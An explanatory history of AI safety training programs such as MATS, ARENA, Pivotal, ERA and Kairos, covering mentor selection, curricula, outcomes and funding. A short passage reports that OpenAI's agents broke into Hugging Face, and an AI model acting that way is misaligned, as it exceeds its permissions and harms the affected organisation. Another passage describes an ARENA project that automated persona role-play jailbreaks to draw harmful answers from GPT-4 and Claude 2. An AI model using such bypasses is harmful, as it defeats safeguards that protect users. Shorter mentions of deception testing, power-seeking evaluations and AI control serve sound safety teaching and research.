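The mentors' research changed as their number grew. The 17 mentors for winter 2022–23 still included theorists such as Nate Soares of MIRI, along with Richard Ngo, who had written the Cambridge curriculum, but they also included Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models. By summer 2023 most scholars were no longer doing theory. About a third of their final projects involved testing models for dangerous behavior or demonstrating it, and a fifth were in interpretability.

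In summer 2026, MATS fellows could join streams from Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK's AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. ARC, a small group in Berkeley, looks for strong mathematicians to help explain how neural networks behave. This work falls under theory, which remains one of MATS's seven broad tracks. The others are empirical research, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding organizations or building the field.

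The biggest change to mentoring is the "megastream", a coalition of mentors who share one application. At the start of the program, Anthropic hosts a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations pitch projects. Fellows get about a week to try some out before listing their preferences. From the second week, each fellow works on a project under the person who pitched it, sometimes with help from other mentors. MATS names "Evan" as an example of such a mentor, presumably Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic.

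Many people in this stream later take jobs at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. For them, the fellowship is partly a long trial with possible employers. Such a trial would have been hard to arrange in 2021, when the program had one mentor and few organizations were hiring.

MATS is still expanding. Its *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week program that began on September 28, the first autumn cohort under a new schedule of three cohorts a year.

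### Advisors choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows

Kidd picked the mentors for summer 2022 himself, mostly choosing people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at Lightcone's Berkeley offices, where he was working. He later thought this was an arbitrary way to make decisions that could steer a young field for years. For summer 2023, the program's leaders reviewed forms from would-be mentors. They asked how much each research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what the field could learn from trying it, and what the mentor would do without MATS. They also considered each scholar place separately, since a new mentor's first scholar might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

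MATS then replaced this with what Kidd calls a "chain of trust". Because MATS staff can't judge every kind of research, they choose expert advisors to rate prospective mentors, and the accepted mentors choose fellows. Fellows often choose their own projects. Staff oversee each step.

For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of about 223 scholars, but MATS expected to take only 80. To rate them, staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisors came from AI safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The median applicant got ratings from four of them. As a rule, MATS accepted anyone with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, then chose some with scores between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly in case the advisors shared a bias. For returning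 mentors, it also looked at ratings from their earlier scholars.

By summer 2026 there were 275 mentor applicants and 30 advisors. Kidd says MATS rejected about 80% of the applicants, which would leave 55 mentors, not 100. The mentors in large team streams may not all have applied individually, or his percentage may be too high.

When MATS first explained the system, it kept the advisors anonymous so that they would rate colleagues honestly. A reader on LessWrong objected that outsiders couldn't trust a process that began with people they couldn't identify, and that they learned very little from knowing how many advisors worked at AI companies or grantmakers. MATS later named some of the advisors. This seems a reasonable compromise, since readers can judge the kind of person MATS consults without learning who gave which rating.

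Kidd says he tried from the beginning to understand how Open Philanthropy, the program's main funder, made its decisions and to reproduce the process by recruiting the experts it consulted or would consult. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, worried that this meant choosing mentors to please a funder. Kidd disagreed, saying that the funder's staff had discussed research directions with MATS in the early days, but that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting them. His answer addresses direct control but not indirect influence, because a funder has little reason to intervene if the program already asks the experts the funder would have asked.

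The last step, in which mentors select fellows, has become more centralized. Until recently, each stream reviewed its own applicants. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis from May 2026 that is not on MATS's own website, describes summer 2026 as the first cohort with a central review of applications, after which streams still ranked the finalists. The analysis also reports that references from AI safety organizations were the type most strongly associated with selection. These references correlated only modestly with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work, and other parts of the application explained most of that correlation.

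At each step, people already in the field decide who joins it, and some of those they admit soon help choose the next entrants. Alex Cloud went from fellow to co-mentor in a single round, according to Turner and Cloud's *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*. Marius Hobbhahn, another former scholar, founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and returned as a mentor. The small group of 2021 and 2022 can therefore still influence the program through people its members have never met.

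That group overlapped heavily with effective altruism, but advisors and mentors can judge research without sharing the movement's views. Many mentors set their own tests, such as Nanda's, which takes about ten hours, so applicants can impress them without knowing anyone. MATS also reserves some places for research that most advisors don't favor, which helps mentors from outside the usual networks.

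Kidd also uses the advisors' judgments to refer mentors to other programs. He says at least 100 rejected mentors are good enough to supervise fellows, and for the past two or three years he has passed such names to as many programs as he can find that seem to be doing good work.

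## 2022 to 2026: Redwood Research's bootcamp and its successor ARENA

The Cambridge course taught people why AI might be dangerous, and the first MATS scholars began by rewriting forum posts, but neither program taught anyone to build a neural network. In January 2022 Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure tried to fill this gap with the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a three-week course in Berkeley.

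The organizers designed the bootcamp for effective altruists. In Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, they said they expected to invite "about 20 technically talented effective altruists" and promised to cover all their expenses. In the end, 28 people took part. Redwood Research's call for the next run, *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, was only slightly more open. Anyone could apply, but selection would strongly favor people who wanted to work on alignment "or other parts of effective altruism", a phrase that treats alignment as one part of the movement's work.

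MLAB's teaching format came from outside the effective altruism movement. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of App Academy, a full-time programming school that Shlegeris had attended and enjoyed. So MLAB was much more like a coding school than like the Cambridge course's weekly discussion groups.

### Eight hours a day of pair programming

Before arriving, participants practiced handling arrays of numbers in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. In the first week they wrote a program that renders images, rebuilt an image-recognition network called ResNet layer by layer, and made a small copy of PyTorch. In the second week they built two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. To check that they had built BERT correctly, they loaded its published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) into their own code. The third week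 covered reinforcement learning, more interpretability, and ways to split training across many processors. Those who stayed for an optional fourth week worked on projects and asked alignment researchers questions.

Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, on top of lectures and readings. Shlegeris thought people learned faster by building small things than by reading papers or trying to reproduce them in full, because they found out sooner whether they had understood.

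In the final survey, participants said they were surprised that the main curriculum didn't include more about alignment. Apart from interpretability, the only day on an alignment problem was an optional one about getting a model to report what it knows. Shlegeris had left the subject out on purpose. He thought alignment research on existing models takes basically the same skills as understanding those models in general, so people might as well study the models first and apply the skills to alignment later. Participants could still pick up the arguments about AI risk in conversation, since they ate with alignment researchers at Constellation, the shared office that hosted the bootcamp.

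Redwood also used MLAB to recruit. It hired three participants and three teaching assistants, and made an offer to another participant, who took a different effective altruist job instead. About two-thirds of the 28 participants were students who couldn't start work yet, so Redwood may have made offers to nearly half of those who could.

### The second run and the first copies

For the second run, in August 2022, Redwood planned about 40 places and expected half to go to students and half to professionals. Its staff had spent much of the time since January on their own interpretability research, so they planned to teach it more systematically. They also considered adding more mathematics. Applicants needed to be strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied math.

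Redwood Research has not held a third MLAB. It states on its website that it has no plans for another run and offers the curriculum on request. Several readers of the 2022 announcement had asked for the material to study alone, and one was thinking of organizing an unofficial version in Finland, but Redwood had not made the curriculum public.

Other groups organized shorter versions of MLAB anyway. In February 2023 organizers in Cambridge advertised a two-week bootcamp called CaMLAB for March and April. Rio P, an organizer of a bootcamp in Oxford from September 23 to October 7, 2023, described it as a two-week MLAB for just under ten people. Participants built an image renderer on the first day, a ResNet on the second, their own backpropagation code on the third and a GPT model on the fifth. They then had three days of transformer interpretability and two of reinforcement learning. The published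 schedule has no days on BERT or on splitting training across processors. WMLB, a related bootcamp, had condensed MLAB in much the same way the year before.

### ARENA makes the material public

ARENA was the copy that lasted. Its founder, McDougall, later worked on interpretability at Anthropic and then Google DeepMind. The first run had only five full-time participants. ARENA advertised the second, a six-week program in London in May and June 2023, as comparable to MLAB or WMLB but with more time for difficult material and projects. The organizers planned to pay each participant roughly $3,000 to $4,500, which ARENA no longer does.

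According to O'Rourke and McDougall's report *ARENA 2.0*, the curriculum drew on MLAB, on Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, and on feedback from the first run, which had itself drawn on MLAB and Hilton. Unlike MLAB, ARENA put its exercises online for anyone to use. By the time of the report, more than 2,800 people had visited the site and over 300 had joined a Slack workspace for people studying the material.

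Participants in 2023 liked the transformer and interpretability material best, giving it a median score of 9 out of 10 for being well structured. Reinforcement learning got 6, and a chapter on training large models got 5. People who had hoped to learn about large-scale training, or about training models on human feedback, complained that the ready-made software libraries they used hid the details. They wanted to build things themselves, which fits Shlegeris's theory of how people learn. But the organizers had also tested the later chapters less thoroughly, which could explain the low scores. The organizers decided to drop the chapter on training large models and move its most important parts elsewhere.

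### The two syllabuses compared

| Subject | MLAB, January 2022 | ARENA, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Build an image renderer, a ResNet and a small copy of PyTorch | PyTorch, image-recognition networks, optimization and backpropagation |
| Transformers | Build BERT and GPT-2, then adapt them to new tasks | Build, train and generate text from GPT models |
| Interpretability | Apply various techniques to ResNet and GPT-2 | A larger set of methods, several of them developed since 2022 |
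| Reinforcement learning | Deep Q-networks, policy gradients, use on language models | The same, plus newer ways of training language models |
| Training large models | Three ways to split the work across processors | No separate block |
| Evaluations | None | One week, including AI agents |
| Final project | Optional fourth week | Last week |

ARENA inherited MLAB's emphasis on building things, its pair programming and most of its first three subjects, but it now teaches more about safety itself than MLAB did. It added the evaluations week between the 2023 run and the fourth run in 2024. For 2026, McDougall wrote a chapter on alignment science, and other staff added material on AI control, which studies how to prevent harm from a model even if it is misaligned.

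MLAB and ARENA also have some people in common. Conmy explained favorite parts of MLAB to a general audience in *Technical AI Alignment*, and later joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team and gave talks at both ARENA runs in the first half of 2026.

### One exercise from each block

Participants learn neural network fundamentals, including how backpropagation works out the change each weight needs. In a network with one weight, w, that multiplies its input, x, the output is 6 if w is 2 and x is 3. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is (6 − 10)² = 16. The derivative of this error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 3 = −24. Because the derivative is negative, increasing w reduces the error. Raising w by one hundredth of 24, to 2.24, gives an output of 6.72 and an error of about 10.8. Backpropagation extends this calculation to networks with many layers, working backwards from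 the error.

**Transformers and interpretability.** After building a transformer, participants study how a trained one produces its answers. One exercise, which ARENA offered as sample material in its call for the seventh run, reproduces a paper on indirect object identification. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", GPT-2 tends to continue with "Mary". Participants run the model on a sentence with different names, then copy one component's internal values from that run into the original run. If the answer changes, the component probably helps produce it. Repeating this for other components and the connections between them shows which parts of the model work together to choose the name.

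In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Participants build a deep Q-network, which estimates how much total reward will follow from each possible action. The training target for an action is r + γ × max Q, where r is the immediate reward, γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and max Q is the estimated value of the best next action. For example, if an agent earns a reward of 1 for keeping a pole balanced, γ is 0.9 and the best next action has an estimated value of 5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network's estimate was 4, training moves it closer to 5.5. Later in the week, participants use related methods to train language models on human preferences. The 2026 version adds training with rewards that a program can check, such as a reward for correctly answering a math problem.

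To learn language model evaluation, participants choose a possible danger, think through how it could cause harm, and build a multiple-choice test for it. Someone worried about models seeking power might ask whether an AI office assistant should accept passwords it doesn't need. Participants use a language model to generate more questions, then test current models with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build and learn to test agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps.

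In the last week of the program, participants reproduce a research paper or try a small project of their own. One group in 2023 automated a way to bypass models' safeguards by having the models play a character. The group tested the method across 43 kinds of misuse and got GPT-4, Claude 2 and a third model to produce harmful answers. Several participants from that run kept working on their projects long after the program ended.

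### How much do participants learn?

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of 10 before the first day and again on the last. In the fifth run, ARENA found that average ratings rose by about three points. The reports on ARENA 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 give similar results.

| Run | Participants | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 |
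| 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 |
| 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

Participants almost certainly learned a lot, since four cohorts reported gains in every subject. But without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the gain ARENA caused. Motivated people with technical backgrounds would learn something from any five weeks of full-time study. They might also rate themselves generously after five weeks they enjoyed and ARENA paid for.

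The ratings could also understate what people learned. Some participants in the sixth run said they had rated themselves too highly at the start because they hadn't known how much there was to learn. ARENA then began asking participants how accurate their first ratings had been. In the seventh run, roughly equal numbers thought their ratings had been too high, too low or about right. In the eighth, most thought they had been about right, a sizable minority thought they had been too low, and only two people thought they had been too high. These answers give no consistent reason to adjust the gains in either direction, though they are also self-assessments.

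ARENA also asked participants how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone, and their answers suggest that the size of a gain is a poor guide to what the bootcamp added. In the fifth run, ratings for evaluations rose the most, by 3.6 points, but participants thought they could have learned that material in 1.3 weeks. Ratings for interpretability rose by 2.7 points, and participants thought that material would have taken them 3.1 weeks. The eighth run had the same pattern. Some of its participants also found the evaluations exercises less polished than the earlier ones, and only one of the 26 chose that week as a favorite.

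Average estimates of the time needed to self-study the whole curriculum ranged from 9.3 to 10.8 weeks, compared with four taught weeks at ARENA. People often misjudge how long things will take, so this is only rough evidence that ARENA doubles the speed of learning. One participant in the eighth run thought speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to do the work at all. That seems plausible, because the exercises are free online and many people who start a free course never finish it.

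A better study could give the same practical test to participants and to applicants who narrowly missed a place. ARENA already sets applicants a coding test, which it could repeat at the end of the program. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures beyond self-reports, but the later reports still rely mainly on surveys.

ARENA's job figures also need careful interpretation. Eight people from the fifth run had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, but most already had those jobs when they arrived. All six people with confirmed positions at the end of the eighth run had received their offers before it began. Two others were in hiring processes that had come directly from their time at ARENA. Longer follow-up might show a larger effect, since many participants were only beginning to apply for jobs.

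Most participants had also decided on the field before they came. Across the four runs, their average confidence that AI safety was right for them was between 7.4 and 8.3 out of 10 at the start and between 8.4 and 8.7 at the end. Something other than ARENA probably first persuaded most of them to work on AI safety.

### What the copies carry over

ARENA's material has spread much further than MLAB's. In the summer of 2025, OAISI, an AI safety group in Oxford, held the second run of ARBOx (Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford), a two-week version of the ARENA syllabus (OAISI, 2025). It had morning lectures, short talks over lunch and pair programming for the rest of the day. Participants built the smallest version of GPT-2 and spent half their time on interpretability and the rest on reinforcement learning and reproducing papers. The organizers looked mainly for postgraduates and working professionals,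 who didn't need a connection to Oxford.

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp's *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a six-week program for 12 people, with five weeks of remote study based on ARENA and a week of research in person. Effective Altruism Finland created the program jointly with a Finnish AI safety center. At an effective altruism conference in Berlin in 2023, several of the movement's organizers had also asked about using ARENA's material. The movement's local groups therefore helped spread the syllabus, though little in the exercises would identify them as effective altruist.

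The syllabus does carry over a choice of research topics. Redwood expanded the interpretability material when its own staff were working on the subject, and in 2023 ARENA spent 8 of its 24 taught days on transformers and interpretability. O'Rourke and McDougall thought so many new researchers chose interpretability partly because programs like theirs had produced abundant teaching material on it. An early decision by a few people can thus influence what newcomers study years later, even if they don't know where the exercises came from. ARENA has since broadened its syllabus, though interpretability still gets a full week. One participant in 2026 asked whether it should get less, given that AI companies' priorities had changed.

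Organizers can also add material that the exercises leave out. ML for Good, a bootcamp for beginners, borrows from both MLAB and ARENA. In *ML4G 2.0*, its organizers explain that they hold many more workshops on strategy, governance and the ideas behind AI safety. Two people could therefore do the same programming exercises at different bootcamps, but one could hear much more about why the work matters.

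The same skills are useful for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. After the 2023 run, one critic suggested that ARENA had simply trained potential capabilities researchers. McDougall replied that participants also gained contacts, motivation and a sense of community, which made them more likely to choose alignment. One participant preferred alignment but expected that they might have to take a capabilities job because alignment funding was scarce.

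McDougall's reply is weaker for people who study the exercises alone, since they don't meet anyone. In 2025, ARENA decided to put more of its effort into supporting these learners and the bootcamps it calls "ARENA clones". It planned recorded lectures, walkthroughs of important exercises and guidebooks for outside teaching assistants.

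## 2020 to 2026: fellowships and student programs that began in local effective altruist groups

Local effective altruist groups also created research programs. Stanford's existential-risk initiative, SERI, began offering students paid summer research in 2020, and organizers in Switzerland and Cambridge set up similar fellowships in 2021. The Swiss and Cambridge fellowships at first covered several threats to humanity, but both have since changed their names and now focus mostly on AI.

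### CHERI moves from Geneva to London

A former director of Effective Altruism Switzerland conceived the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), and Naomi Nederlof of the local group EA Geneva ran it. The EA Forum page *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* describes CHERI as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, gave Nederlof $34,064 for up to ten students to do six weeks of research in summer 2021. Another grant paid for four more students referred by other summer programs.

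Ozzie Gooen, who assessed the application, explained the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's report *May 2021* (2021). Gooen thought EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of researchers to longtermism and could clearly run events. Gooen was less sure about the students, because the program was for people at Swiss universities and the best of them might choose Stanford's program instead. Gooen hoped that other places with many effective altruists would copy the program if it worked.

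CHERI soon began deliberately recruiting outside the movement. A 2022 survey, *Assessing SERI/CHERI/CERI summer program impact by surveying fellows*, found that CHERI's fellows were about one standard deviation less committed to existential-risk careers than fellows at Stanford and Cambridge, and that they changed more over the summer. The survey attributed this to CHERI having fewer applicants to choose from. Naomi Nederlof replied that CHERI had also picked some people because they knew little about existential risk or effective altruism. Newcomers were a riskier choice but might gain more, since a committed applicant would probably find a similar place elsewhere. Most applicants new to the subject had come through Swiss university newsletters.

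Before ChatGPT came out, a program that effective altruists had founded and funded was already selecting some people from outside their circle, who had heard about it through an ordinary university mailing.

In 2023 the fellowship ran for eight weeks in Geneva, where CHERI (2023) hoped its close contacts with policy organizations would attract people interested in governance. A year later the program became the Pivotal Research Fellowship and moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that also housed BlueDot and the MATS extension. One reader asked why Pivotal would leave Switzerland for a city that already had similar programs. Pivotal Research (2024) answered that the Swiss network was small and that a fellowship alone couldn't build a bigger one, because participants leave after a few months. Nederlof became an adviser, and Tobias Häberli of CHERI and Tilman Räuker,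 a former research manager at ERA in Cambridge, took over as co-directors.

Pivotal's London fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The summer 2026 fellowship offered nine weeks with mentors from organizations such as Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, then up to six more months of funding for strong projects (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). Pivotal also held its first biodefense fellowship that August. Häberli has since announced on LessWrong, under the name tobias h, a longer AI fellowship that starts on January 18 and lasts at least 15 weeks.

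### A Cambridge fellowship narrows to AI

Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded the Cambridge fellowship during the pandemic. It was part of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which began at the university in April 2021 and had BlueDot's Dewi Erwan as an adviser. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* records a grant of $509,543 from Open Philanthropy in March 2022. The grant came through a call for outreach projects that would bring in more people who wanted to improve the long-term future.

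That summer about 650 people applied for 24 places, by one reader's count, and more than 60% of those who got in were undergraduates. The reader complained that hundreds of rejected applicants had spent hours on the long application and received no feedback. The organizers had made it long so that applicants would explore the research and organize their ideas, and several applicants said they had learned something. Another reader, who had applied, said the hours would have been well spent even without an offer.

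In December 2022 the fellowship left CERI and became a separate nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). CERI went back to being a student group. In *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, nandini (2023) expected the fellowship to have supported over 60 people by the end of summer 2023. The 24 places in 2022 and 31 fellows in 2023 account for 55, so the first cohort, in 2021, was probably very small.

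ERA still covered a wide range of risks in 2023. According to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023), fellows studied climate tipping points, biological threats and new AI designs, and one was writing a PhD on US nuclear weapons strategy. Open Philanthropy funded that summer too, with about $822,620. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, lists the grant under growing "the EA community" in *Existential Risk Alliance* (2023). Open Philanthropy describes it in *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* as support for the community of people working on global catastrophic risks. Since the grant is the same, the difference must lie in how the funders describe their own work.

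ERA later dropped its other subjects to focus on AI. It said that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers, that its AI alumni had done well, and that it worked closely with two university centers, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Krueger AI Safety Lab. It also shared an office with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. ERA (2026) advertised its next fellowship with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face that July. The fellowship runs for ten weeks from January 2027 and has tracks in technical safety, governance and "technical AI governance", which covers questions such as how a regulator could use hardware to check that a developer is following the rules.

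Other campuses had similar programs. The University of Chicago's effective altruism group hosts the web page of the Chicago School of Existential Risk, a 12-week summer fellowship on AI and biosecurity.

### A summer program made of university lectures

Both fellowships were designed for students who could already do research. In summer 2022, the Machine Learning Safety Scholars program accepted undergraduates even if they knew no machine learning. Its organizers came from the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks had co-founded with Oliver Zhang of MATS. Thomas Woodside answered applicants' questions.

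Scholars studied remotely for nine weeks, from June 20 to August 19. They spent the first two weeks on an open MIT course in machine learning. In the next three, they learned deep learning from University of Michigan and New York University lectures and a Hugging Face tutorial, starting with simple image classifiers and building up to the methods behind language models. Hendrycks wrote the lectures and assignments for the following three weeks, which covered how accidents happen in complex systems and how to make models robust, monitor them for unexpected abilities, and make them honest. Week 8 included a discussion of existential risk, and the last week was for a project.

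The Cambridge reading course had used the opposite order, spending three weeks on why AI might be dangerous before any on techniques. The order differed because the programs had different purposes. The Machine Learning Safety Scholars program was meant to prepare undergraduates for experimental research, which requires knowing how to train a network. Good lectures on the basics were already free online, so the organizers didn't need to write their own.

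The organizers added office hours, a Slack workspace, fixed times for working together, and $4,500 for each scholar who finished. Scholars covered about three weeks of university lectures each week, which took 30 to 40 hours. The payment came to roughly $12.50 to $17 an hour, which the organizers compared to what undergraduates earn as research assistants, so a student who needed a summer job could afford to take part.

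The program's organizers were insiders and advertised it on the Alignment Forum, though its syllabus alone would not distinguish it from a university summer school.

### Campus AI safety groups get their own support

Some local AI safety groups already existed in early 2021, when ten of their leaders tested the Cambridge course. Most groups active by 2025 had started after FTX's collapse. Students could learn about AI in these groups without first weighing it against other causes, such as malaria or factory farming.

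Groups usually run a reading group on recent papers, an introductory fellowship in the same format as the effective altruist ones, and research projects for members who want to go further. Some also teach technical skills. OAISI in Oxford, for example, runs a two-week version of ARENA.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) continued to support university AI safety groups after they separated from effective altruist groups. Its team for student groups developed a mentoring program for the people running them. In October 2024 the program moved to a new organization, Kairos. *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) presented it as one of two existing programs that Kairos would take over. An experienced organizer helped a newer one settle on a strategy and plan the semester. They worked together for three weeks at first, and usually continued for the rest of the term.

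Open Philanthropy had been funding student groups directly. It first handed the funding of effective altruist groups to CEA, and in 2025 it closed its university program and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy said it valued the groups as much as before but that organizers needed more active help than it could give. Kairos combined funding and mentoring in one program, Pathfinder, which accepts only groups working on AI safety or policy. Effective altruist groups have to apply to CEA.

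Kairos started with two programs, only one of which was spun out of CEA, although people on the Effective Altruism Forum call Kairos itself a CEA spinout. The other, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), began in 2023 with a student AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and was on its fifth round when Kairos took it over. SPAR participants spend 5 to 20 hours a week for three months working remotely with a researcher on a technical or governance project.

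Kairos had three staff at the start of 2026 and 12 when it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for its next two years. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an earlier grant of $886,285. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, and SPAR expected to accept over 500 people from its latest 6,000 applications. Kairos (2026) also counted about 80 former participants in full-time AI safety jobs, whom it found using an AI agent and then checked by hand. Kairos believes it was the main influence on a large share of them, but that is its own judgment, and some would surely have entered the field through another program.

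One reader of the announcement asked how Kairos would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. A campus organizer replied that Kairos screens for people who care about making AI go well, and that even training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably be worth it, because safety has so few people. The reader wasn't convinced, and asked whether a program that trains equal numbers of both would speed up or slow down AI progress if that progress needs nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. The organizer was considering the ratio between the two groups, while the reader was considering the speed of progress. Adding ten of each to a field of 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers improves the ratio from 9 to 1 to about 8.3 to 1, but it also gives capabilities research ten more people. Whether that is good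 depends on whether safety work can catch up or whether faster progress is dangerous in itself.

### Is a campus group a university route?

A student who joins a university AI safety group and then gets into MATS might say that they came through their university, but the group may not be independent of effective altruism.

Its founders are students, but many organizers learned how to organize in the effective altruism movement. One organizer in Hungary began with a university effective altruism group, which grew into a city group and then a national one before its team branched out into AI safety. Topaz, of Kairos, lists effective altruism conferences, local group meetings, 80,000 Hours career coaching and the Cambridge reading course in an Effective Altruism Forum profile.

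Most groups get their money from Coefficient Giving through Kairos. Kairos also thanks Coefficient Giving's staff, and Asya Bergal in particular, for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund when it made CHERI's first grant in 2021, so a handful of grantmakers have influenced student programs from the beginning.

The Cambridge reading list and ARENA's exercises also come from projects with effective altruist founders. Both are public and free, so a new group has little reason to write its own teaching materials.

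In the round that funded CHERI, the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, also gave up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new AI safety lab at Cambridge, which later became one of ERA's partners. Adam Gleave, who assessed the grant, wrote that effective altruism had influenced a large fraction of the people in AI safety. He considered this a failure to reach the much larger number of AI researchers with no connection to the movement, and hoped academic labs would recruit them.

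Most campus groups are not independent of effective altruism in their founders, funding and materials, but their members could still be. A first-year computer science student can see a poster, attend a reading group and apply to SPAR with no contact with the movement beyond its funding. CHERI's experience with newsletters suggests that such students were easy to find even in 2022.

There are probably many more of them now. SPAR's 6,000 applications were up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos reports that many people across its programs became interested because of recent events such as the Hugging Face attack or Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Many of the new applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones rose too. Effective altruist groups can hardly have more than doubled in half a year, so most of the growth must have come from elsewhere. Some of it could be existing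 members who applied because of the news, and an applicant who mentions the Hugging Face attack may still have heard of SPAR from a friend in an effective altruist group.

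## 2021 to 2026: shared offices in Berkeley and London

ARENA and Pivotal hold their programs at LISA, a London building full of AI safety organizations, and Redwood held its bootcamp at Constellation in Berkeley. A student who learns of ARENA from a campus poster, with no prior contact with effective altruism, will still spend five weeks among those organizations. People from outside the movement may therefore get to know it after they arrive.

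### What an office adds to a fellowship

In early 2023 Hoagy Cunningham was doing independent research on a grant, mostly in the British Library, and hardly spoke to anyone. That April, Cunningham joined an office in Moorgate, central London, that housed a MATS cohort, and describes the effect in LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers*. People there were discussing a paper on superposition, the way neural networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Cunningham emailed some thoughts about it to another researcher, who suggested talking to Lee Sharkey. Sharkey had made progress on the same idea but had no time to continue, so Cunningham took over the work and Sharkey became Cunningham's MATS mentor. Cunningham's work that summer led to an early paper on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the stored concepts, and then to a job offer from Anthropic. Cunningham guesses that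 without the office, the chance of getting into MATS would have been about 50%.

LISA used this testimonial in a fundraising appeal, so it probably describes one of the best cases. Most of what the office provided residents was more ordinary, including desks at any hour, lunch and dinner, meeting rooms, and help with visas and housing. Organizers who bring 30 people to London for five weeks would otherwise have to arrange much of this themselves.

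The other tenants are harder to replace. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, an interpretability company, says its first full-time research hire was an ARENA graduate she had met in the office. BlueDot found extra facilitators there at the last minute for workshops with the UK government. According to LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Joseph Miller, an engineer visiting from the research nonprofit FAR AI, was following up a paper by Arthur Conmy and could ask Conmy about it directly.

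Constellation explains such benefits with an idea from economic geography. Organizations in the same field often cluster in one place, as technology companies did in Silicon Valley, because they can share workers and investors. They also pick up tacit knowledge, which people learn from experience but rarely write down. A new fellow could read every paper on a method without learning that three groups had tried it and given up. Most fellowships last only a few months, so hearing this over lunch in the first week could keep the fellow from spending much of the program on the same method.

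### Constellation, from longtermist office to research center

Redwood Research created the Constellation office and at first ran it. In a 2021 hiring notice, Redwood said Constellation was meant to help "longtermist organizations" share knowledge and work together. Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure also told bootcamp applicants that the office was for people working on "long-termist projects". Staff from MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Lightcone and Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center often worked there.

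These organizations had overlapping leadership as well as a shared office. Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, sat on its three-person board with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. By May 2023 people from about 20 organizations used the space, according to Good Ventures' *Constellation*, the record of a grant towards the office. Some of Open Philanthropy's own staff still worked there, so grantmakers could have lunch with potential applicants. This probably helped them judge those people well, but it also gave anyone in the building an advantage over equally good researchers elsewhere.

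Thomas co-founded Constellation and moved from running Redwood to running the office. The Org's *Nate Thomas* now lists him as Constellation's former chief executive. The interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, previously worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was part of the early movement.

Constellation is now an independent nonprofit with seven floors and more than 25 resident organizations. It has grown quickly, from over 100 people a week in a 2025 job notice, *Program Manager, Community*, to over 200 in its 2026 *Expression of Interest*.

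Constellation used to describe itself as a longtermist office and now describes itself as a center for AI safety and security. It says it wants to reduce the risk of people permanently losing control of civilization to AI, of mass deaths or extinction, and of authoritarian regimes that become impossible to remove. This is close to a list of existential risks, though an event could kill millions of people without being existential.

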